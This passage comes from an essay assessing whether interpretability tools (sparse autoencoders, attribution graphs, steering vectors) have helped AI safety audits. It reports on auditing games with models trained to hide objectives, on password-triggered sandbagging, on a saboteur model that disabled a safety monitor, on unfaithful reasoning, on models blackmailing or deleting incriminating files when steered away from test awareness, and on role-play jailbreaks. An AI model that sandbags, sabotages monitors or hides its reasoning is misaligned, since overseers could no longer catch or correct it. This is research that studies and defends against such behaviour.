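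One feature represented the biases described in the Oxford study. In ordinary documents, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or its biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements set out as a dialogue, with the assistant about to reply. The feature was active in all 100. When they removed the dialogue formatting and kept the words, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. (Poems were the subject of one of the biases.)

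Five related features showed a similar but less consistent pattern. They were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the texts without dialogue formatting. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had absorbed the biases into the assistant's character, so that they were present in every conversation and influenced the answer when the topic allowed.

To test this, they suppressed the bias features. For a one-line poem, the probability that the model would add a rhyme about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In another test, the model listed top law schools and then changed the subject. In 50 samples, it told the reader to call the emergency services about crimes 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%. The model was not directly trained to write the extra rhymes or to recommend emergency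 calls, so these features seem to represent its general aim.

Chocolate was different because the researchers had directly trained the model to add it to recipes, and the model had developed a separate tendency to do so. When someone asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, most of the push towards "chocolate" came from features that had little to do with reward models. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a developer who relied on this method would leave the separate tendency in place.

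These experiments explain how the hidden objective affected the model's answers, which searching the training data could not do, but they don't show that an auditor would have discovered the objective this way. A feature about reward-model biases that is active in every conversation would certainly look suspicious, but an auditor would first have to find it among 10 million others. The transcoder's training data, like the original SAE's, also included the documents that described the biases.

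### Known and unknown targets

In March 2025, the month Marks's team published its game, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from SAE features generalised worse than ordinary linear probes on raw activations. The probes were meant to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request they had not seen in training. The linear probes also needed much less compute, since they did not require training an SAE first. SAE probes had seemed worth trying because, if SAE features correspond to a model's real concepts, a probe built from a few of them might ignore misleading cues and work better on unfamiliar data. The disappointing results were one reason the team made SAEs a lower priority.

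The DeepMind team thinks SAEs are more helpful for discovering something unexpected than for detecting something researchers can already specify. If a developer has examples of harmful requests, a probe can learn directly from them, and adding an SAE as an intermediate step can only lose information. An auditor who lacks examples may learn more from a list of active features. The DeepMind results are therefore compatible with the successes of Teams 1 and 2, which were looking for an unknown objective.

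But SAEs have since done poorly on unknown objectives too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the rest from example conversations. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

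The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most effective addition was a tool that used a second language model to write many different text openings for the suspect model to complete, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools got above 50%. None of these three tools required access to the model's activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Another tool, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

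The SAE tool did help in at least one case. One model quietly argued against AI regulation when the subject came up, and in one version the agent never discovered this through conversation. The tool listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, including groups labelled "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The agent guessed correctly from this list and designed questions to confirm its guess. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the generally poor results partly to the length of such lists, since the agent has to judge which features matter without knowing what it is looking for. They also found that a tool could reliably produce useful evidence by itself and still fail to help the agent, which might use it too rarely or misread the result.

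AuditBench is a fairer test of the need for SAEs than the original game because it includes many models and compares the tools directly. But it measures how well one agent used them, and that agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. An experienced researcher might get more out of the same list of features. The SAEs also came from Goodfire and, unlike the SAE in the original game, had not been trained on the documents used to plant the behaviours. That may be why interpretability tools seemed to help Anthropic's agent in July 2025 much more than SAEs helped the agent here. If so, SAEs are most useful when an auditor can train them on the suspect model's own data, and an auditor who has that data can also search it.

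### Models that hide their ability, and models that sabotage

A model can also hide its abilities by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to identify the sandbagging ones.

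One of the two, code-named Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless its prompt began with a password made of special tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The red team also gave some harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. Another decoy was a copy of the weaker model with extra layers that did nothing.

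The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and running linear probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had given high deception scores for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives in other models, and the team didn't trust them. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution restored its full performance on a task, which exposed the model. The team still misclassified three of the five models, partly because it ran out of time and partly because the same training improved some harmless models.

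The blue team did not use SAEs because it would have had to train one for each model. Taylor and colleagues later tried them on the two sandbagging models, using Goodfire's SAEs for the Llama model both were built from. Some of the most active features were about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama, which was not sandbagging, was about refusing unethical requests. The original model had not explicitly refused anything, and an auditor could easily have mistaken this feature for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

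The AI Security Institute was more positive in its own summary, which calls probes and SAEs "useful for identifying sandbagging" but fragile and easily confused. That reasonably describes how probes performed during the game, but the claim about SAEs relies on an analysis by people who already knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that such results are weak evidence about a real audit.

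Anthropic's next auditing game did not involve SAEs. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, given a crashing safety monitor to repair, stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

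The automated agent would have caught only one saboteur without Bowman. Its summaries of individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports omitted this evidence because the harmless models also misbehaved in various ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide the sabotage, and some stated their intentions in their written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that make only subtle, deniable mistakes to be much harder to catch. Their result shows that careful reading is enough to catch overt sabotage, but not whether SAEs would help catch the subtler kind.

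### A planned use of an older idea

Olshausen and Field could not have planned an audit of a language model, so the safety use of sparse coding was unplanned at the first grade and belongs to Yaqub's Walpolian type, like the use of linear probes. SAEs for language models are different, because the 2023 teams named deception and monitoring among their reasons for the work, and Olah, one of Bricken's co-authors, had described both the audit and the auditing game by 2019. Marks's team set out to test a use that people already had in mind.

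The auditing game came almost three decades after the study of the visual cortex, and in a different discipline, but only about a year and a half after the first SAEs on language models, and many of the same people worked on both. Bricken and Cunningham also worked on the study of the bias features, Bricken worked on the saboteur test, and Ewart helped to lead AuditBench. This fits the sceptics' expectation that the inventors of a method will often be its main users.

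Most of the evidence suggests that the audits did not need SAEs. Team 3 won without them, conversational tools did better in AuditBench, and reading was enough to identify the saboteurs. SAEs came closest to being necessary with the model that opposed AI regulation, where conversation alone had failed, though the successful follow-up questions were still ordinary prompts. The suppression experiments did depend on SAE features, but researchers used them to explain an objective they already knew.

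Sheshadri and colleagues report that methods developed for the auditing game influenced later audits of production models. Anthropic also used its auditing agents while assessing Claude Opus 4 before release, but the findings that went into that assessment came mainly from an agent that held hundreds of conversations with the model, not from the investigator with interpretability tools. In the audits described here, SAEs have contributed little to decisions about models that the public uses.

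## Attribution graphs and unfaithful reasoning, and whether a demonstration counts as a use

A sparse autoencoder shows an auditor which features are active, but not how they led to the model's answer. An attribution graph shows part of that path. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used graphs to study three maths problems that Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had solved step by step in writing. In one, the written reasoning matched the model's internal steps. In the other two, the chain of thought was unfaithful, meaning it misstated how the model had reached its answer.

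Developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would like to know when that reasoning is unfaithful. But behavioural tests had already shown that it often is, and a demonstration on three maths problems falls far short of an audit.

### From a prompt to a graph

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers built a replacement model with more interpretable parts. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, explains that this model replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, like the one the team used on the model with a hidden objective. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP output at that layer and later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

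These features don't reproduce the original model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that supply whatever the features miss. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so a graph that depends heavily on them is clearly incomplete. The transcoder doesn't replace the attention layers, so the researchers run the original model on the prompt, record each head's attention weights, and hold them fixed. Since both the errors and the attention weights change with the prompt, each graph describes only one prompt.

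With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. Suppose feature $s$ is present with strength $a_s$ and writes to the stream in direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ at the same token reads the stream along direction $e_t$. In simplified form, the direct influence of $s$ on $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

If $a_s$ is 2 and the product of the two directions is 0.6, then $s$ adds 1.2 to the input of $t$. When an attention head carries information from an earlier token, the head's matrices and fixed attention weight transform $d_s$, but the influences on $t$ can still be summed. They couldn't be if attention varied, because a feature could then also change which tokens the heads read from.

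The researchers start at the token the model produced and work backwards to the features that raised its score, then to the features that activated those, and so on to the prompt. They remove the nodes and connections that contribute little, and manually group features with similar meanings and roles into "supernodes", such as one for Texas. A trained reader can often find the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours.

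The graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests hypotheses about the original. To test them, the researchers intervene on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

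Some of this evidence is not independent, because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey's team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

### A square root and two cosines

In the first problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as one of its steps. The graph showed that it did this by taking the square root of 64, so the written step was faithful.

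The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They called this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true. They couldn't rule out a computation that their method had missed. For example, the model may have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

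The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the 4 in the hint combined with features for dividing by 5 to produce 0.8, which the model then reported as the cosine. The model had worked backward from the user's answer, though its written solution started with the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues called this motivated reasoning. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so a reader making a rough check might well have accepted 0.8.

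Two experiments supported this account. In the first, the researchers inhibited each group of features in the motivated-reasoning graph, and each time the features later in the graph became less active. Inhibiting the features for "4 divided by 5 gives 0.8", or those for starting the number with an 8, made the model less likely to start with an 8. Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 also moved the answer away from 0.8.

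The second experiment varied the answer the user suggested. With the cosine, the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at the suggested answer. With the square root, it sometimes second-guessed itself but always computed the root of 64 as 8 and finished with the correct answer.

### What the graphs left out

The graphs do not explain why the model used the hint. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph can show that information from the hint reached the later steps, but not why the attention heads read from the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that features related to flattery or using hints were involved, but they had no way to trace them.

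The three problems were also favourable cases. The team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the paper's examples are successes. The team describes the reasoning example as "somewhat artificial" and acknowledges having had a clear guess about what it would find, which an auditor often lacks.

Attribution graphs are not yet the auditing tools that Olah, a co-author of the paper, had hoped for in 2019. The team wrote that an auditor using them may "get lucky" on some problems but would very likely miss important ones. Finding no dangerous reasoning in an audit, they wrote, would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

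### Evidence from behaviour

Researchers had known for about two years that written reasoning can be unfaithful. Young (2026) reviews the earlier experiments in *Lie to Me*. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much this changed the answer varied considerably from task to task. In January 2025, two months before the graphs were published, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported that seven models without special training in reasoning rarely mentioned the cues that had influenced them. Reasoning models generally mentioned them more often.

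The best-known figures come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes their method. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model adopted the hinted answer, another model checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The article notes that these questions were easier to cheat on than many real tasks, since a model could repeat the hint without reasoning.

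Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. He had earlier judged one set of 10,276 answers with three different methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Some of the variation between studies may therefore come from how the answers were judged. The type of hint also matters. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

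Researchers had planted the cues in all these tests. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether one place is south of another, and then asked again with the two swapped. The correct answer is yes to exactly one of the two questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always denied that a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, sensibly reasoning that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that places on different continents can't be compared in this way.

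The researchers sampled ten answers to each question in 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was far more accurate on one question than the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
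| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking budget | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking budget | 0.04% |

In earlier versions of the paper, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. They fell when the team removed ambiguous questions, and the team estimates that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is more than the total rate for nine entries in the table, so ambiguous questions could account for most of the lowest rates. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are too high for ambiguity to be the main cause. When the researchers let models answer "N/A", Haiku's rate fell, but only to 4.76%.

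Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also contradict itself because a different word order leads it to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could be honest but inconsistent. However, in a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument without the factual inconsistency that would suggest faulty recall.

Arcuschin and colleagues also used linear probes on activations that Llama 3.3 70B produced before it had written any reasoning. The best probe predicted about two thirds of the variation in how often the model would say yes to different types of question. This suggests that the bias often comes before the reasoning, although the researchers ran no interventions to confirm it and say they have no full account of the mechanism.

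### What the graphs added

Claude 3.5 Haiku has one of the highest rates of unfaithful reasoning in the table, so Lindsey's team could have studied it on ordinary questions. They instead chose a cosine problem, which let them set up a clear contrast, and suggested that future work look at unfaithful reasoning in the wild.

Researchers could detect the unfaithfulness on the cosine problems without a graph. Knowing that the model had no calculator was enough to tell that it was making up the calculation, and anyone who could chat with it could vary the hint and see the answer follow. A behavioural test can show that a suggestion of 4 leads to 0.8, but the graph explained how, by identifying the features that carried out the division. The inhibition experiments showed that those features mattered to the answer.

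The graphs may be more useful when a model's answer is correct and there is no hint to vary. In the same paper, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other using a memorised addition table to find that the last digit was 5. The model's description was wrong, but nothing in its answers revealed this. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. This discrepancy is harmless, but the same method could in principle expose a more worrying one.

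Lindsey and colleagues argue that attribution graphs are mainly useful for generating hypotheses. Once researchers have a guess, they can often test it with a simpler tool such as a linear probe, as Arcuschin's team did with the bias towards yes or no. But guessing correctly may be the hardest part, which is a good argument for using graphs in general. The argument is weak for the cosine problems, because the researchers already had the right guess.

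### A poem with a planned ending

The same paper's study of rhyming poems is a much better example of a graph leading to an unexpected hypothesis. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because language models produce one token at a time, the researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

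Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by promoting features for making comparisons, which helped to produce "like".

The team tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". When they suppressed both endings and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some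 words.

Follow-up work has mostly asked which models plan and where in the model the plan is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between being able to read the coming rhyme from the activations at some position and being able to change the rhyme by replacing those activations. Only the second shows that the model uses the information at that position. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the line break where the model could plan the next rhyme. The closest equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B responds only to the words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who had both worked on attribution graphs, attributes planning ability to larger models.

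Lindsey and colleagues did not propose a safety use for the poem result. They noted that, as in the cosine problem, the model worked backwards from an ending to what came before it. Safety researchers are clearly interested in models that plan ahead, but they don't need to inspect couplets to keep a model safe.

The two studies used the same method on the same model. The poem study's result contradicted the researchers' expectation but has no evident use in safety, while the cosine study was relevant to safety but came out roughly as they expected.

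### After the demonstration

Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed a version of the method for open models, which Anthropic soon released as open source. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features and graphs, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations.

Lindsey and colleagues had wondered whether a program could learn to detect unfaithful reasoning from a recognisable pattern in a graph. Two later papers come close to this idea. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) checks each step of a model's written reasoning by building a separate graph for it. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) trains a classifier on the shape of graphs from models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than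 unfaithful ones. But "unfaithful" here describes an incorrect answer, so a classifier of this kind may catch wrong answers and still miss a correct one with a misleading explanation, as in the addition problem.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also uses attribution graphs to trace why a reasoning model writes "Wait" before it revisits a step. It finds that the largest contributions come from features specific to the model's reasoning training. The paper does not claim that the model's reasoning is unfaithful.

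Behavioural tests that don't use attribution graphs have continued to find unfaithful reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into a model's private reasoning, such as an instruction to itself to avoid mentioning Lincoln, and later asked the model about its answer. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the insertion's influence only 5.1% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 1.0% of the time.

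*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compares explanations of a model's behaviour made with and without interpretability tools. It tests each explanation by changing the prompt and checking whether the model reacts as the explanation predicts. The tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone, even for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. The written reasoning may have helped the transcript's readers, which would make it harder for any tool to improve on their explanations. The same method also uncovered many new cases of unfaithful reasoning from the model's behaviour alone.

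The clearest evidence of practical use is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model. It lists attribution graphs among several interpretability methods that the company "experimented with" as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The assessment found increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but none that affected the decision to release the model. The graphs therefore did not change that decision, though they may have made the company more confident in it. That added confidence should be small by the standard Lindsey's team set in 2025.

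Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, seems to offer a more striking example. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of the model, reports that interpretability techniques regularly revealed internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had hoped for. However, the summary refers to interpretability techniques in general, so it isn't evidence for attribution graphs in particular.

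### Why the maths problems are not yet a use

Lindsey's team had an explicit safety aim from the start. They wanted to understand models partly to assess whether they are fit for purpose, and in the paper they propose auditing models for hidden reasoning. Olah had described auditing as a goal six years earlier. Exposing unfaithful reasoning was therefore planned, at the third grade. The team had not planned to discover that the model plans ahead when writing poems, but that finding has no safety use to classify.

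The same researchers made the finding and first applied it in a single paper. Open-source tools helped outside researchers adapt the method within months, and Anthropic used it in a release assessment less than a year later. Linear probes took far longer to reach safety work. This case is much closer to Google DeepMind's description of a team that promptly tests its own discoveries.

Explaining the model's reasoning on the cosine problem required the graph, but varying the hint was enough to expose that reasoning as unfaithful, without access to the model's internals. Behavioural tests have measured unfaithful reasoning in dozens of models, whereas the graphs explained a few examples in one. The addition problem is better evidence that someone might need a graph, because neither the answer nor the explanation looked suspicious. Nobody has yet produced similar evidence for reasoning that hides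 something dangerous.

A demonstration counts as a use if someone wanted the answer for some further purpose. The maths problems were a successful test of the method, but nobody needed to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at 0.8 for any other reason. In the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used graphs to learn about a model that the company was about to release. This does count as a use, even though the graphs did not affect the release.

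## Findings that surprised their finders and were then used for safety

Several interpretability findings surprised the researchers who made them and were then used for safety, usually soon afterwards. These are the strongest candidates for unplanned uses, and nearly all of them involve adding a direction to a model's activations. The discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes was also a surprise, but it had no safety use.

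### Steering vectors and a maze

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest way to get one is to take the activations on one input and subtract those on a contrasting input. Anthropic did the same subtraction for its defection probe, but used the result only to read activations. To steer a model, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with $h + c\,v$, where $v$ is the vector, while the model processes a new input. A positive $c$ pushes the model towards the first of the two contrasting inputs, and a negative $c$ towards the second.

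Alex Turner, a safety researcher, and his collaborators studied a small network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference in its activations a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the network ignored the cheese. Turner then made a "top-right vector" that drew the mouse towards the top right corner in a range of mazes. The two vectors also worked together, within limits. Some readers had not expected a vector to carry over from one maze to another. It was unclear what the vector changed, but it may have altered the network's representation of the maze rather than its goal.

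Turner was already thinking about larger models. He speculated that simple arithmetic on activations could change what a network values, which he called the "algebraic value editing conjecture", and he ended by asking readers to predict the results of his team's forthcoming experiments on language models. He was highly uncertain how much the technique could do, and said it might make only superficial changes of style.

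Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, presented the technique as a way to control language models without further training, using ordinary prompts to specify each vector. They acknowledged that earlier researchers had also steered with vectors, but had found them by training. Years before that, people working on image generators had made a portrait smile by adding a "smile vector". The idea therefore predates the maze work, though that work seems to have encouraged Turner's team to try steering language models without training. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, later averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, such as factual and invented answers, so that the quirks of any one pair matter less.

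So although the maze result was a surprise, Turner's team already had controlling language models in mind before they tried it, and they applied the method to language models themselves. Later safety work needed access to activations, but it probably didn't need the maze result, since Zou and colleagues developed similar methods in the same year.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

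In September 2025 Anthropic used steering vectors to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model behaved impeccably in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it often remarked that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind's team, the experiment came from a casual "I wonder what happens if" thought about steering the model to treat its situation as real. When Anthropic's researchers tried this, the model blackmailed people more often.

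The system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes a more orderly process. The researchers conducted what they believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. They compared SAE features in an early version of the model with those in the final one. They also investigated evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and the comparison led them to concentrate on it. On the tempting scenarios, the features that had strengthened most during training included ones for fake content, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety.

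They then collected 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They repeated the tests for each direction, subtracting it at every token.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
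|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong steering might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also tried ten random SAE features at the same strength as the others. None produced a misaligned action in the tempting scenarios. The effect seems real, but it is small and imprecisely measured. Eight bad answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any steering. Anthropic concluded that the new model improved partly because it recognised tests.

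The steered figure may differ from the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. A direction for "this is a test" might also include part of the model's representation of good conduct, in which case removing it would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing. Anthropic's researchers thought this unlikely because their prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct, but they couldn't rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted files that incriminated it without the written reasoning that usually accompanies such an act.

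Google DeepMind's team calls a vector from a single pair of prompts the best method in this experiment, ahead of SAE features. Anthropic's system card supports only a weaker claim, because it does not rank the two kinds of direction in its text, and the researchers scaled them differently, so the results are not directly comparable. In longer simulated conversations, one SAE feature (fake or suspicious content) and one prompt pair (fictional against real) each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The SAE had also helped to show that evaluation awareness was growing, whereas a prompt pair is useful only to someone who already knows what to suppress.

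It is hard to think of a simpler method that would have worked. Anthropic could have discarded every transcript in which the model mentioned a test, but the model might also recognise tests without saying so. More realistic tests would help, but Google DeepMind's team points out that models can recognise text written by another model, which rules out most easy ways of producing such tests. The audit therefore needed access to the model's internals, but it didn't need an explanation of them, and Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanism.

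Tim Hua, a researcher at the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, was already working on a similar project when the system card came out. His team had trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, and had steered them into showing their deployment behaviour during tests. If two groups arrived at the same use at about the same time, it can't have been very hard to foresee once models had started to remark on their tests.

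Anthropic tried steering again before it released Claude Opus 4.5, partly with prompts from Hua's project. The model mentioned tests less often, as Sonnet 4.5 had, but this time its rate of misconduct hardly changed. Hua tentatively suggested that Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled its own tests, so the model's good behaviour depended less on believing it was being tested. He wanted to see steering strong enough that the model never mentioned a test. A commenter replied that the model might still recognise tests and only stop mentioning them.

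Anthropic has used the method to assess two models before their public release. In the first assessment, it showed that a perfect score was partly misleading.

### The Assistant as one character among hundreds

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the direction that Christina Lu's team found after a month or two of open exploration. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that fitted it. Chen and colleagues had used a similar method to find directions for character traits.

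They then looked for the direction along which these averages varied most. In every model, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the roles fell in nearly the same order (the correlation between any two models was above 0.92). The Assistant, meaning the model answering without a role, was almost at the consultants' end. Lu's team defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the mean for the Assistant's ordinary answers and the mean for the roles, so that others could reproduce it. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer, but after they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B became mystical and theatrical under stronger steering.

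Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, tell the model to play a character who would help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 of these prompts, which succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a character to play, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the same kinds of questions.

Steering a model constantly towards the Assistant might interfere with ordinary work, so the team designed a method that acts only when the model departs from its usual character. They called it activation capping:

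$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v\cdot h - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a threshold set near the Assistant's typical reading. If the threshold is 5 and the current reading $v \cdot h$ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and brings the reading up to 5. If the reading is 6, the minimum is zero and $h$ stays the same.

Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. This is useful but not a strong defence, because a 60% cut from those success rates would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The team also chose the layers and the threshold by how well they did on these tests, so the figure may overstate the benefit. The reduction is relative to an unprotected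 model, not to one with a classifier or more safety training.

The axis also helped the team study drift that occurs without an attacker. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant, but they drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. Drift does not always cause harm. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that had just played the demon was more likely to answer a harmful question.

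Protection against jailbreaks is probably the clearest unplanned use among the recent cases. Nobody had named it as the project's goal. In Yaqub's terms, it is Bushian, meaning that an untargeted search helped with an existing problem. But the finding and the use were barely separate, since the same team published both in one paper, and so far the use has been demonstrated only on open models.

### A villain among the features

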